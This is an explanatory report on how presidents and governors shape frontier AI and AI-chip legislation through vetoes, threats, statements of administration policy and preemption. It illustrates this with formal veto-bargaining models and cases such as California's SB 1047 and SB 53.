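# How government opposition shapes frontier AI legislation

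## What executive opposition is and which AI bills it meets

Executive opposition to legislation occurs when a president, a governor or their officials use formal powers or informal pressure to stop or change a bill. In the United States, the strongest of these powers is the veto, the refusal to approve a bill that the legislature has passed. Most opposition comes earlier and is less visible, such as a remark at a press conference, a policy statement before a floor vote, a letter from an agency or a phone call to a committee chair.

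Since 2023, AI bills have met most of these kinds of opposition. The dispute centres on frontier AI bills, which put legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. California enacted the first such law in the United States, SB 53, in September 2025. A year earlier, its governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). The veto matters less outside the United States. The British government controls most of Parliament's timetable and can decline to bring a bill forward. In the European Union, member governments negotiate the text of laws.

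### What the bills demand

A frontier AI bill normally begins with a threshold that limits it to a few companies. Utah's HB 286 covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and imposed its heaviest duties only on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same 10^26 figure.

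The core duty is usually to publish a safety plan. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The bill also creates a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Legislature's analysis. Some duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of revenue, such as the transparency report that the law firm ZwillGen says must accompany each new or substantially modified model. Utah's bill would have set a 15-day deadline for incident reports and given whistleblowers a right to sue.

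A later law, Illinois's SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, starting in 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of that revenue, so such a law probably affects developers more through disclosure and audits than through fines.

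Two other kinds of AI bill face opposition from the same presidents and governors. A bill on high-risk uses regulates how AI is used in settings such as hiring, lending or housing, mainly to prevent discrimination. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example. Because such a bill covers employers, banks and landlords as well as AI companies, many more firms have a reason to complain to the governor. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) describes wide-ranging state bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, that governors vetoed or derailed because they considered the bills too onerous for the industry.

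Chip bills restrict sales to China of the processors that train and run advanced models, or of the machines that make those processors. They bind sellers such as Nvidia rather than model developers. The executive has its own stake in these bills because a president can use export licences in bargaining. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion column, argues that the chip bills before Congress in late 2026 would write the controls into law, so that no future president could trade them away. A president who resists a chip bill may therefore be defending his own discretion, whatever his view of the industry.

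### From committee to signature

A bill in Congress starts in a committee of one chamber, which holds hearings, rewrites the text and decides whether to send it on. Agencies can testify or write to members at this stage. The whole chamber then debates the bill and votes on it. Shortly before this floor vote, the White House budget office may issue a statement of administration policy (SAP), which formally sets out the administration's position for Congress. The other chamber goes through the same steps. If the two chambers pass different texts, their negotiators agree on one, in a formal conference or informal talks, and both chambers vote again.

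These final negotiations suit an executive that wants a provision removed, because few people take part and time is short. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the White House typically lobbies at this stage for last changes to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a successful lobbying effort to keep a chip bill called the GAIN AI Act out of the NDAA, and the president never had to use his veto.

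The defence bill can also work against the president. Congress has passed one every year for half a century, so a sponsor who attaches a measure to it forces him to accept the measure or reject the whole bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicted that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the 2026 bill because he wants the defence money. That is a little too strong, since Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode the veto.

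The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Threats and Vetoes in the George W. Bush and Obama Administrations* sets out the rules for presidential action on a bill. Once both chambers have passed the same text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on it. He may sign the bill, let it become law without his signature, or issue a return veto by sending it back with his objections to the chamber where it began. Congress can override a return veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to pass the bill again. Neither chamber has to attempt an override, and leaders often don't when they lack the votes.

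A pocket veto is harder to undo than a regular veto because Congress cannot override it. It occurs when Congress adjourns during the ten days, preventing the bill's return, and the president does not sign it. Fisher (2001), in *The Pocket Veto*, calls this power "absolute" because no override is possible. Supporters have to introduce a new bill and pass it through both chambers.

Congress rarely overrides a veto. By the end of 2019, presidents had issued 2,580 vetoes and Congress had overridden 111, about 4 percent. That total includes pocket vetoes, which Congress cannot override, so the rate for return vetoes is somewhat higher. George W. Bush and Barack Obama vetoed 24 bills between them, and Congress attempted 12 overrides and succeeded in five.

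### How governors differ from the president

Every governor can veto a bill, but the vote needed to override varies by state. MultiState, a government-relations firm, counts 37 states that require two-thirds, seven that require three-fifths and six that require a simple majority. States also differ in whether they calculate the fraction from all elected members or only those present. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures' *Inside the Legislative Process*, California, New York, Colorado and Utah require two-thirds of all elected members, Virginia and Connecticut two-thirds of those present, and Illinois three-fifths of all elected members. If 30 members of a 40-seat senate attend, a two-thirds override takes 20 votes when the rule counts members present and 27 when it counts all elected members. Under the second rule, an absence has the same effect as a vote against the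 override.

Governors also have tools that the president lacks. In 44 states, according to Ballotpedia's *Line item veto authority over state budgets*, they can strike single items from a budget, but this is little use against a frontier AI bill, which spends almost nothing. The amendatory veto is more relevant because it lets a governor return a bill with specific recommendations for changing it. Illinois Policy's *Illinois' gubernatorial veto procedures* lists it among that governor's four veto powers. New York governors can get similar changes by negotiating a chapter amendment, a second bill that amends the first and is agreed on before the governor signs the first. Not every governor has a pocket veto. In Colorado, an unsigned bill becomes law, according to Colorado Senate Republicans' *Understanding the Colorado Veto Process*.

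### Party control

Government is divided when different parties control the executive and at least one legislative chamber, and unified when one party controls them all. The Bush and Obama administrations both issued far more veto threats under divided government. Excluding spending bills, the Congressional Research Service counted seven written threats from the Bush administration in the Congress of 2005–2007, when Republicans held both chambers, and 107 in the next, when Democrats held both. The Obama administration's count rose from eight under Democratic majorities to 104 under Republican ones. Both peaks came at the end of a second term, when a president no longer faces re-election, so party control may not fully explain the increases.

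Governors sometimes veto bills passed by their own party. In MultiState's ranking of state veto rates for 2025–2026, the two highest belonged to California and Colorado, where Democratic governors vetoed bills from Democratic legislatures. AI bills have also met opposition from executives of the same party. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it, and a Republican White House opposed a Republican's bill in Utah. MultiState goes further and concludes that governors veto more under unified government, because one party controlled six of the ten states with the highest veto rates. The ranking does not support that conclusion, since roughly three-quarters of all states were under one party.

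Divided government returns in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all Democrats voted to override, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The override pivot, the member whose vote decides whether the override succeeds, would therefore be a Republican in both chambers.

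### Preemption

A state bill can face opposition from the president as well as the governor. The president cannot veto it, but he can promote preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law by statute, but whether a president or an agency can do so alone is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither has the authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trump's executive order of December 2025 works more indirectly, by calling for lawsuits against state AI laws and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

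Federal statutes can preempt state AI laws to different degrees. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of a frontier AI bill. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November 2026 to make it a minimum standard instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. A federal bill can thus regulate developers while overriding stricter state laws, so an executive that supports it may in effect be opposing several other bills.

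### Forms of opposition

The forms of opposition differ in how far they commit the executive. A veto commits it fully. A veto threat in the president's or governor's own name, spoken or written, is the next strongest, because he can't abandon it without losing some credibility. A statement that advisers would recommend a veto is weaker, because the president remains free to overrule them, and the Congressional Research Service reads it as a possible opening for negotiation. A statement that the administration opposes a bill, with no mention of a veto, is weaker still, but a veto can follow even then. Bush vetoed three bills that his administration had only said it opposed.

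An agency letter may come from people with no formal power over the bill. In February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable", which is blunter than most veto threats. A private call leaves no public record unless someone discloses it, so any count of executive opposition is probably too low. An executive's silence is hard to interpret, since six of Obama's 12 vetoes followed no written threat.

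This ranking reflects how firmly the executive has committed to opposing a bill, not necessarily how much its opposition affects the outcome. A private call to the right committee chair might kill a bill that would have survived a public threat with a few amendments.

### Three outcomes

"Influence" can mean that a bill dies, passes in a weaker form, or passes unchanged. A bill's death is the easiest of these results to observe but the hardest to attribute to an official's opposition. MultiState counts 191,600 bills before state legislatures in the 2025–2026 sessions, of which fewer than 19,000 reached a governor. Nine in ten bills fail before anyone can veto them, so one that fails after an official objects might well have failed anyway.

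Comparing successive versions of a bill can show that it was weakened, but not who obtained the change. An earlier version of the MATCH Act, one of the 2026 chip bills, would have stopped firms such as the Dutch company ASML from servicing certain machines. The later version lets them do so with US permission. Eastland calls this a small win for the equipment makers and does not credit it to the White House. If a bill passes unchanged, the executive may have lost, or it may never have intended to carry out its threat.

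Whether opposition killed a measure or only weakened it also depends on whether one follows the bill or the policy. The veto of SB 1047 killed the bill, but much of its purpose survived in SB 53, so the policy was weakened and delayed by a year. The Congressional Research Service's figures have the same problem because its analysts did not track whether threatened bills later became part of other legislation. Some of the bills they recorded as failures may have become law under another number.

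| Bill | Who opposed it | How | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (2023) | France, Germany and Italy | Joint paper during negotiations | Passed in 2024 with binding duties |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2024), high-risk uses | Governor Ned Lamont | Veto threat | Died |
| Colorado AI Act (2024), high-risk uses | Governor Jared Polis; later the US Justice Department | Reservations at signing; lawsuit | Signed; narrower replacement in 2026 |
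| California SB 1047 (2024), frontier AI | Governor Gavin Newsom | Veto | Died; milder SB 53 signed in 2025 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (2025), high-risk uses | Governor Glenn Youngkin | Veto | Died |
| New York RAISE Act (2025), frontier AI | Governor Kathy Hochul | Demand for changes before signing | Signed in weaker form |
| GAIN AI Act (2025), chip exports | White House | Lobbying on the defence bill | Removed from the bill |
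| Utah HB 286 (2026), frontier AI | White House | Letter to a legislative leader | Died |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026), frontier AI | White House | Executive order against state AI laws in general | Signed |

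## How a veto threat changes a bill: the bargaining model

Governors in New York and Connecticut changed or stopped AI bills without vetoing them. Political scientists explain such results with models of veto bargaining, in which one side writes a proposal and the other can only accept or refuse it. In these models, the power to veto can shape a law even when nobody uses it, and a legislature often has good reason to doubt a veto threat.

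### Take it or leave it

The original model, in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), concerned local votes on public spending in which officials propose a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. Oregon school districts, one of the paper's examples, needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit, which rose by 6 percent a year from a base tied to each district's spending in 1916. A district that lost the vote could not exceed that limit. Romer and Rosenthal showed mathematically that officials who want the largest possible budget can win a bigger one when the fallback budget is lower, because voters then lose more by rejecting the proposal.

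The legislature proposes a bill, the executive signs or vetoes it, and a veto leaves the status quo in place. Each side has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and judges every other policy by its distance from that point. The acceptance set contains every bill the executive likes at least as much as the status quo.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly a state regulates frontier AI developers, with 0 for no duties. The state has no frontier AI law, so the status quo is 0. The legislature's ideal point is 8 and the governor's is 3. Without a law, the governor is three points from what he wants, so he will sign any bill up to three points too strict for him. His acceptance set runs from 0 to 6. The legislature passes a bill at 6, the closest to 8 that he will sign.

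In general, when the status quo *q* lies below the governor's ideal point *p*, the strictest bill he will sign is 2*p* − *q*. A governor who wanted 2 would sign nothing above 4, so a one-point change in his ideal point moves the bill by two points, but only in the middle of the range. A governor who wants 4 or more will sign the legislature's ideal bill, so his veto has no effect. A governor who wants no regulation will sign nothing that the legislature would want to pass.

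The possibility of an override can raise the limit on what the legislature can pass. If the override pivot's ideal point is 3.5, the pivot prefers any bill up to 7 to the status quo and would vote to override a veto of it, so the legislature passes 7. The governor likes this bill less than having no law, but Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, assume that he signs it anyway, since even a small penalty for being overridden makes signing better than a veto that will fail. If the pivot's ideal point were 2.5, the pivot would accept bills only up to 5. The governor would accept bills up to 6, so the legislature would ignore the possibility of an override and pass 6. Because an executive who expects to be overridden may sign instead, the rarity of overrides is weak evidence that the pivot is unimportant.

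### Concessions before any threat

In this example, the legislature wanted 8 but passed 6 without being threatened, because it knew what the governor would refuse. Softening a bill this way, before the executive has said anything, is called an anticipatory concession. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one can infer nothing about the veto's power from the number of vetoes, since in the basic model the veto changes policy without ever being used. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron suggests that this "silent tempering" of bills may matter more than the laws that presidents have blocked or reshaped in open bargaining.

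Anticipatory concessions are hard to measure. Comparing a bill's successive versions will miss them if the sponsor had already softened the first draft with the governor in mind. The comparison can also overstate concessions, because a sponsor who expects to bargain may include duties that he is ready to give up. Removing them then looks like a concession even though he loses nothing he wanted. The model doesn't help, because it includes only the bill that passes and no drafts. The ideal comparison would be with the bill that the same legislature would have passed under a governor with no veto, but nobody can observe that bill. Cameron notes the same difficulty for Congress, because there are no presidents without a veto to study.

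The exact figure of 6 is also somewhat doubtful, because the model assumes that the governor will sign a bill that leaves him no better off than no law. Economists have run many laboratory experiments on a similar problem, the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Cameron and McCarty report that proposers typically offer more than theory predicts, and that responders sometimes reject small offers that they should accept in theory. The ultimatum game differs from a veto game in several ways, most importantly because it has no status quo that can vary. Still, a real legislature would probably stop somewhat short of 6.

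### When the legislature has to guess

Veto threats and vetoes both occur in practice, and the usual explanation is that the legislature is uncertain about the governor's preferences. If it knew exactly what the governor would sign, it would learn nothing from a threat, and a veto would never happen.

This version of the model ignores the override and assumes that the legislature faces one of two governors without knowing which. The accommodating governor wants 3 and will sign anything up to 6, as before. The resistant governor wants 1.5 and will sign nothing above 3. A bill at 3 is safe because both would sign it. A bill at 6 gains twice as much if the governor is accommodating and nothing if he is resistant, so it gains more on average only if the chance of facing the accommodating governor exceeds one half. In Cameron and McCarty's notation, the legislature chooses the riskier bill if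 π < (*m* − *e*)/(*m* − *q*), where π is the probability that the governor is resistant, *m* and *e* are the ideal points of the accommodating and resistant governors, and *q* is the status quo. In this example, the threshold is 1.5/3, or one half.

Vetoes happen when this gamble fails. They are more likely when the two sides are further apart, because a more moderate legislature has less to gain from gambling. If the legislature wanted only 4, it would risk proposing 4 instead of a safe 3 only if the chance of a resistant governor were below one quarter. If it wanted 3 or less, either governor would sign its ideal bill, so there would be no veto.

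If the legislature knows the governor is accommodating, it passes 6, which leaves him no better off than having no law. If it mistakes him for the resistant governor, it passes 3, which is exactly what he wants. The accommodating governor therefore has an incentive to announce that he will veto anything above 3. The resistant governor would make the same announcement and mean it, so the legislature learns nothing from hearing it and may as well ignore it. Cameron's book *Veto Bargaining* (2000) treats this as a puzzle for political science generally, because cheap talk ought not to move high-stakes bargaining, yet it seems to.

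### Threats as cheap talk

*Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) gives the best-known account of how a veto threat changes a bill. In its model, the executive makes a statement, the legislature passes a bill, and the executive signs or vetoes it. He faces no penalty for speaking or for breaking his word. Matthews proved that only two kinds of equilibrium exist, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. In one, the legislature passes the same bill whatever the executive says. In the other, the executive's statement reveals which of two groups he belongs to, and the legislature passes either its favourite bill or a compromise in response.

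For example, suppose the governor might also be sympathetic and want a bill at 7.5. The legislature sees a 40 percent chance that he is sympathetic, 20 percent that he is accommodating and 40 percent that he is resistant. If it had to act without hearing from him, its best choice would be a bill at 6, which the sympathetic and accommodating governors would sign and which yields 3.6 points on average. A bill at 8 would yield 3.2, and a bill at 3 would yield 3. If the governor can speak first, a sympathetic one promises to sign, because the legislature then passes a bill at 8, only half a point from his ideal. The other two types threaten a veto. After a threat, the legislature knows that the governor isn't sympathetic and is twice as likely to be resistant as accommodating, so it passes a bill at 3.

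The threat has moved the bill from 6 to 3. The legislature also gains from the exchange on average. It gets 8 points from a sympathetic governor and 3 from the others, for an average of 5, compared with 3.6 without the exchange. This common interest makes the threat believable, but only as a sign that the governor would not welcome the full bill. The legislature still can't tell an accommodating governor from a resistant one, because the accommodating governor would still lie.

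A veto threat is informative only under two conditions. First, there must be a real chance that the executive would sign the full bill without making a threat. A governor who objects to every bill conveys little by objecting to one more. Second, a governor who would sign the full bill must prefer it to the compromise. One who wanted 4.5 would sign the full bill at 8 if he had to, but he would rather have the compromise at 3, so he would threaten a veto too. That threat is a bluff, and Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) explain in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* that bluffs work because other executives make the same threat sincerely.

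Vetoes can still happen after a threat. A governor who wants no law will threaten, receive the compromise at 3 and veto it. In *Veto Threats*, the compromise is the only bill that the executive vetoes, because the legislature passes its favourite bill only after he has signalled that he will sign. Cameron similarly assumes that an executive who makes no threat will sign. Obama's vetoes without a written threat fit this assumption poorly, unless he warned Congress in some other way.

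An executive could also offer evidence of what he wants. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) adds a stage to the veto game in which he can disclose information before the legislature makes its proposal. A governor can't prove what he would sign, but his earlier veto messages on similar bills are close to proof.

### Threats as commitments

A different answer is that an executive suffers for backing down from a veto threat. Ingberman and Yao (1991), in *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment*, assume that the legislature knows the executive's preferences perfectly and that he can change his own incentives by publicly pledging to sign only certain bills. If he later signs any other bill, he incurs a penalty, which might be embarrassment or the anger of supporters who believed him.

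Suppose that for the accommodating governor, who would otherwise sign anything up to 6, breaking a pledge is as bad as an outcome one point further from his ideal. If he pledges to veto anything above 5, signing a bill at 5.5 would put him 2.5 points from his ideal, plus one for the broken pledge. Having no law would put him only three points away, so he would veto the bill. The legislature anticipates this and passes 5. A stricter pledge would backfire. If he pledged to veto anything above 4, the legislature would still pass 5, knowing that he would sign it and take the penalty for breaking his pledge. To bring the bill down to 3, he would need a penalty of three points.

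The governor's pledge has no effect on a bill that has enough votes to override his veto. If the override pivot is at 3.5, the legislature passes a bill at 7 whatever he has promised.

In the commitment theory, the executive makes only pledges that he will keep, so he should never threaten a bill, get part of what he asked for and then sign it, but presidents often do. Cameron and colleagues compared the commitment and cheap-talk theories using 443 bills and found that cheap talk fit the record better. They still regard some threats as commitments, such as George H. W. Bush's "read my lips" promise on taxes. Kernell's *Veto Rhetoric* distinguishes such dramatic promises from the threats in statements of administration policy, which propose changes that would allow the president to sign.

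A threat to veto an AI bill may be less credible because the governor would probably face only a small penalty for breaking it. Voters remember a broken promise on taxes, but few would notice a governor signing an AI bill that he had once criticised. The penalty could be larger if he made the promise to companies or donors whose support he needs.

### Repeated vetoes and reputation

So far the legislature has made one offer, but after a veto it can make another. Cameron and McCarty describe a 2002 proof by Primo that if the legislature knows the executive's preferences, it makes the same offer however many rounds the two sides play. If it is unsure of them, the executive can use a veto to convey information. A veto is more convincing than a speech because the executive risks ending up with no law.

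Cameron developed this idea as sequential veto bargaining. In the example of the accommodating and resistant governors, suppose the chance of a resistant governor is 40 percent and a vetoed bill has an even chance of coming back for another vote. In a single round, the legislature would pass 6 and risk a veto. With a second round possible, it can't open with 6, because the accommodating governor could veto it and hope to get 3 next time. A veto would leave him 1.5 points from his ideal on average, so the legislature opens with 4.5, which is just as good for him, and he signs. The resistant governor vetoes 4.5. The legislature then knows he is resistant and offers 3 if the bill comes back. This strategy yields 3.3 points on average, slightly more than passing 3 at the start.

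In the example, a sincere veto is followed by a concession. Where executives' views vary more widely, some will also veto a bill they prefer to no law, hoping for a softer one. Cameron argues that this incentive is stronger for major bills, because their backers will bring them back after a veto, while a minor bill will probably lose its place on the agenda. Major bills should therefore be vetoed and brought back more often, with smaller concessions each time. Vetoes of major bills should also become less common at the end of a session, when there is no next round to influence. California's vetoed SB 1047 and its milder successor, SB 53, resemble the basic pattern of veto and concession.

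McCarty (1997) argues in *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* that an executive may veto an early bill to build a reputation that wins him better terms on later ones. A legislature that foresees this may make concessions at the start, so bills should suit the executive best early in his term and become less favourable as his reputation matters less. The effect requires a substantial gap between the two sides' preferences, so it is unlikely under unified government, where preferences are usually close. Governors who face new AI bills every year have the kind of repeated dealings with legislatures that the theory describes.

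A veto does not always lead to a weaker bill, however. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, show that the legislature can sometimes do better by starting with a weak bill and moving to a stricter one, a tactic they call leapfrogging. Suppose the governor wants a strictness of either 3 or 5, and would sign a bill at 6 in both cases. The legislature could instead open with a bill at 2. A governor who wants 3 signs it, because he expects no later bill that he would like. A governor who wants 5 is equally far from 2 and 8, so he is willing to veto the first bill and wait for the stricter one. His veto reveals that he wants 5, and the legislature then passes 8. On average, this gives the legislature a stricter bill than passing 6 if the chance that the governor wants 5 exceeds two thirds.

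Leapfrogging requires patient players, and legislators who face elections and short sessions are seldom patient. Ali and colleagues also find equilibria in which the legislature concedes so quickly that the executive gets roughly his ideal bill. Which pattern prevails depends on what each side expects, so we can't tell from the theory alone whether repeated bargaining helps legislatures or executives.

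### Vetoes provoked to assign blame

In all these models the legislature would rather have a law than a veto. Groseclose and McCarty (2000) drop that assumption in *The Politics of Blame*. In their model the legislature knows exactly what the executive will sign, but voters don't. The legislature wants voters to see the executive as extreme, while the executive wants to look moderate. The legislature may therefore pass a bill it knows the executive will veto, even though both sides would prefer a compromise to the status quo.

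Suppose that bills are placed on a scale where 0 means no new regulation and higher numbers mean stricter regulation. Voters want 5 and believe that the governor probably wants 3, but the legislature knows that he wants 1.5. If the legislature passes a bill at 3, he will sign it. If it passes a bill at 6 instead, he will veto it, and voters will learn that he is further from them than they thought. By choosing 6, the legislature gives up three points of regulation to damage his standing with voters.

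The trade makes sense only if voters are unsure of the executive's views, since they learn nothing from a veto by an executive they already know to be extreme. The executive must also care more about the policy than the legislature does, because a legislature that cared as much would accept the compromise. Such vetoes are more likely in election years because both sides then care more about popularity. Groseclose and McCarty estimate that a president loses about two points of approval by vetoing a major bill.

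Cameron lists some signs of a blame-game veto. The opposing party passes a prominent bill by a narrow party-line majority and sends it to the president shortly before an election, and an override fails badly or never comes to a vote. California's 2024 veto is a poor match because it came under unified government. Washington will be a better match after divided government returns in January 2027, with a presidential election due in 2028. A strict AI bill that passes then with few Republican votes may be an attempt to make law or to draw a veto.

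### Where the predictions differ

| Model | When threats occur | When the legislature softens a bill | When vetoes happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known preferences (Romer and Rosenthal) | No reason to threaten | Before passage, without being asked | Never |
| Cheap talk (Matthews) | When the executive prefers a compromise to the legislature's favourite bill | After a threat | When even the compromise is too strict |
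| Commitment (Ingberman and Yao) | When a pledge will win concessions and is costly to break | After a pledge, as far as the penalty makes it believable | Only when an override will follow |
| Repeated vetoes (Cameron) | The veto itself serves as the warning | In the next version, after a veto | When the legislature misjudges the executive or he holds out for better terms |
| Blame (Groseclose and McCarty) | Threats play no part | Only when it wants a law more than an issue | When voters are unsure of the executive's views, especially near elections |

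Some of these differences show up in individual cases. If an executive threatens to veto a bill, wins half of what he asked for and signs it, the threat was probably talk rather than a commitment. Whether the bill's sponsors expected a veto is also informative. In the models of uncertainty, a veto follows a misjudgement, so the sponsors should not have been confident it was coming, whereas in the blame model they wrote the bill expecting it.

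The models also conflict less than the table suggests, because each can be right about different bills. A legislature might soften one AI bill in advance because it knows the governor's views well, but risk a veto on another when it is less sure what the governor would sign.

### Testing the assumptions

A single scale of stringency is a crude description of an AI bill. A governor may accept yearly audits but object strongly to letting whistleblowers sue, while the legislature cares mainly about the audits. The two could then trade one provision for the other, and both could be better off than at any point on the scale. Cameron and McCarty think that most predictions of the simpler models would still hold with more dimensions, but they are less sure about the models in which threats and vetoes convey information.

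Bundling is a more serious complication. Fox and Polborn (2022), in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation*, distinguish projects that benefit both parties from projects that benefit one at the other's expense. Under divided government, the legislature can put both kinds in one package, so that the executive must accept or reject them together. If the accommodating governor values the rest of a package as much as two points on the AI scale, his limit rises from 6 to 8, and the legislature gets its ideal AI bill. Likewise, a veto threat that would stop a stand-alone chip bill may fail when the same text is part of the annual defence bill.

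The models also treat the legislature as a single player with one ideal point. Guenther and Kernell (2021) instead model two chambers and two parties in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*. In their model, a president's threat reaches his own party as well as his opponents. Scattered allies learn from it which provisions to resist, and chamber rules allow even a minority to obstruct. A threat may therefore succeed even when the opposing majority learns nothing from it. The same reasoning probably extends to officials without a veto, since they too can give allies in a legislature a common position.

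The basic model also assumes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is a simplification, especially for governors who can negotiate amendments before signing. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) consider a legislature that offers a menu of bills instead of a single bill. Under conditions that they regard as reasonable, the best menu contains everything between the status quo and the legislature's ideal point. The executive then often gets exactly what he wants. In the original example, the bill would end up at 3 instead of 6. The basic model may understate the influence of a governor who can use New York's chapter amendments, although these are not a menu in the formal sense.

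An executive also cannot always tell where a bill lies on the scale. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) studies veto bargaining in which some policies may be unworkable and the executive may be unable to evaluate them. Frontier AI bills seem likely to cause this problem, because the burden of a safety plan or an audit depends on technical standards that may not exist yet. A governor might veto a bill he would have liked had he understood its effects, or sign one that proves stricter than he thought.

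Finally, an executive or another government can change the status quo. Cameron points out that a president can direct an agency to adopt a policy and then veto any bill that would reverse it, as George W. Bush did in 2008 when Congress tried to ban waterboarding. Each state that passes an AI law also raises the level of regulation that developers face if Congress does nothing. Suppose that state laws have brought this level to 4, that the president wants 1 and that Congress wants 8. The president will veto anything stricter than 4, and Congress won't pass anything weaker. Unless Congress can override him, no federal bill passes, even though both sides dislike the status quo.

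### If the status quo gets worse

Technology can also move the status quo while the law stays the same. If AI systems become more dangerous, having no law gives less protection than it did before. If we read each point on the scale as the amount of protection a law provides, having no law moves from 0 to −2.

The accommodating governor still wants 3, but having no law would now leave him five points from that ideal. His limit rises from 6 to 8, and the legislature can pass the bill it wanted from the beginning. The resistant governor's limit rises from 3 to 5. Romer and Rosenthal found the same effect in budget votes, where a worse fallback strengthened whoever made the proposal. A veto threat becomes less useful because a veto would now leave the governor further from what he wants.

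A worse status quo also makes the legislature less willing to risk a veto. It can now pass a safe bill at 5 or gamble on one at 8. Measured from −2, the safe bill gains seven points and the riskier one gains ten if it is signed, so the gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of a resistant governor is below 30 percent. At the old status quo, the threshold was 50 percent. A more dangerous technology should therefore lead to stricter laws and, for a given degree of uncertainty, fewer vetoes.

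All of this depends on the executive agreeing that the situation has become worse. A serious AI incident might persuade him. Rapid progress might instead make him more worried that regulation would help foreign competitors, and his ideal point would then fall. If it falls from 3 to 2 while the status quo slips to −2, the strictest bill he will sign is still 6.

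## Statements of administration policy

The White House Office of Management and Budget issues each statement of administration policy (SAP) on behalf of the whole executive branch. An SAP contains the administration's position on a bill and often its objections to particular sections.

No statute requires statements of administration policy (SAPs), so each administration can change how it uses them. Political scientist Samuel Kernell's *Introduction* (2005) to a collection of SAPs dates the name to the mid-1970s. The Congressional Research Service's *Statements of Administration Policy* (2016) traces the modern form to the Reagan administration, when the budget office began writing statements on spending bills at every stage. At first only selected members of Congress received these statements, and the budget director, David Stockman, used them in negotiations. The White House now posts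 SAPs online.

### How the budget office writes one

Most SAPs start outside the president's staff. Budget office officials follow bills through Congress and initiate many routine endorsements. Cabinet secretaries also ask for SAPs to speed up or stop a bill, and usually send draft wording with the request. The budget office's Legislative Reference Division drafts SAPs on policy bills, which would include a frontier AI bill.

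The budget office then collects the views of the agencies that the bill would affect. It follows Circular A-19, its directive on legislation, which it last revised in 1979. The procedure, called central clearance, also covers agencies' draft bills, reports and testimony to Congress. An agency can support a bill, oppose it or state that it has no objection. Central clearance is meant to give Congress one position instead of several. If the Commerce Department favoured compulsory audits of AI developers and the Defense Department feared delays, Congress would in principle hear only the position that the budget office settled on.

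The budget office decides which agencies' views to include. In internal guidance from 2000, it told staff not to delay a SAP for late comments, since a complete statement that arrives too late can't influence the vote. It also warned that complaints about many small items would dilute the important ones. Staff can record minor issues and alternative views in an internal part of the document, known as the text "below the stars" because it follows a row of asterisks. The public versions from 2025 and 2026 still end with the asterisks, so readers outside the government can't tell whether all the agencies agreed.

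Budget office officials told Kernell that they never release a veto threat without the White House's explicit consent, even one saying only that a cabinet secretary would recommend a veto, though they sometimes send Congress a favourable SAP without consulting the White House. In presidential archives, Kernell found drafts with blanks where the president's staff could fill in who was making the threat and how strong it was. The officials said consent is needed because every department would like to use the president's veto to protect its favourite policies, and because the president may want to keep some room to negotiate.

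The budget office normally releases the SAP when a bill reaches the floor or the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for most major House bills. An earlier statement would give members more time to make changes, but the bill's text might still change after it. The House defence bill for fiscal year 2027 followed the usual pattern. The Armed Services Committee issued its report on 15 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and the SAP came five weeks later, close to the House vote. SAPs can also come later. Kernell counted about 150 on bills at the stage where House and Senate negotiators reconcile their versions.

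### Letters to committees

An administration that objects to a bill in committee normally sends a letter instead of a statement of administration policy (SAP). The committee may rewrite the bill or never vote on it, so a formal position on the whole text would often be premature. A letter also goes directly to the people deciding what the bill will contain. Kernell reports that letters generally follow the same clearance procedure as SAPs, and that the budget office often bases a later SAP on them. Letters from the White House typically go to the committee without clearance, with a copy to the budget office.

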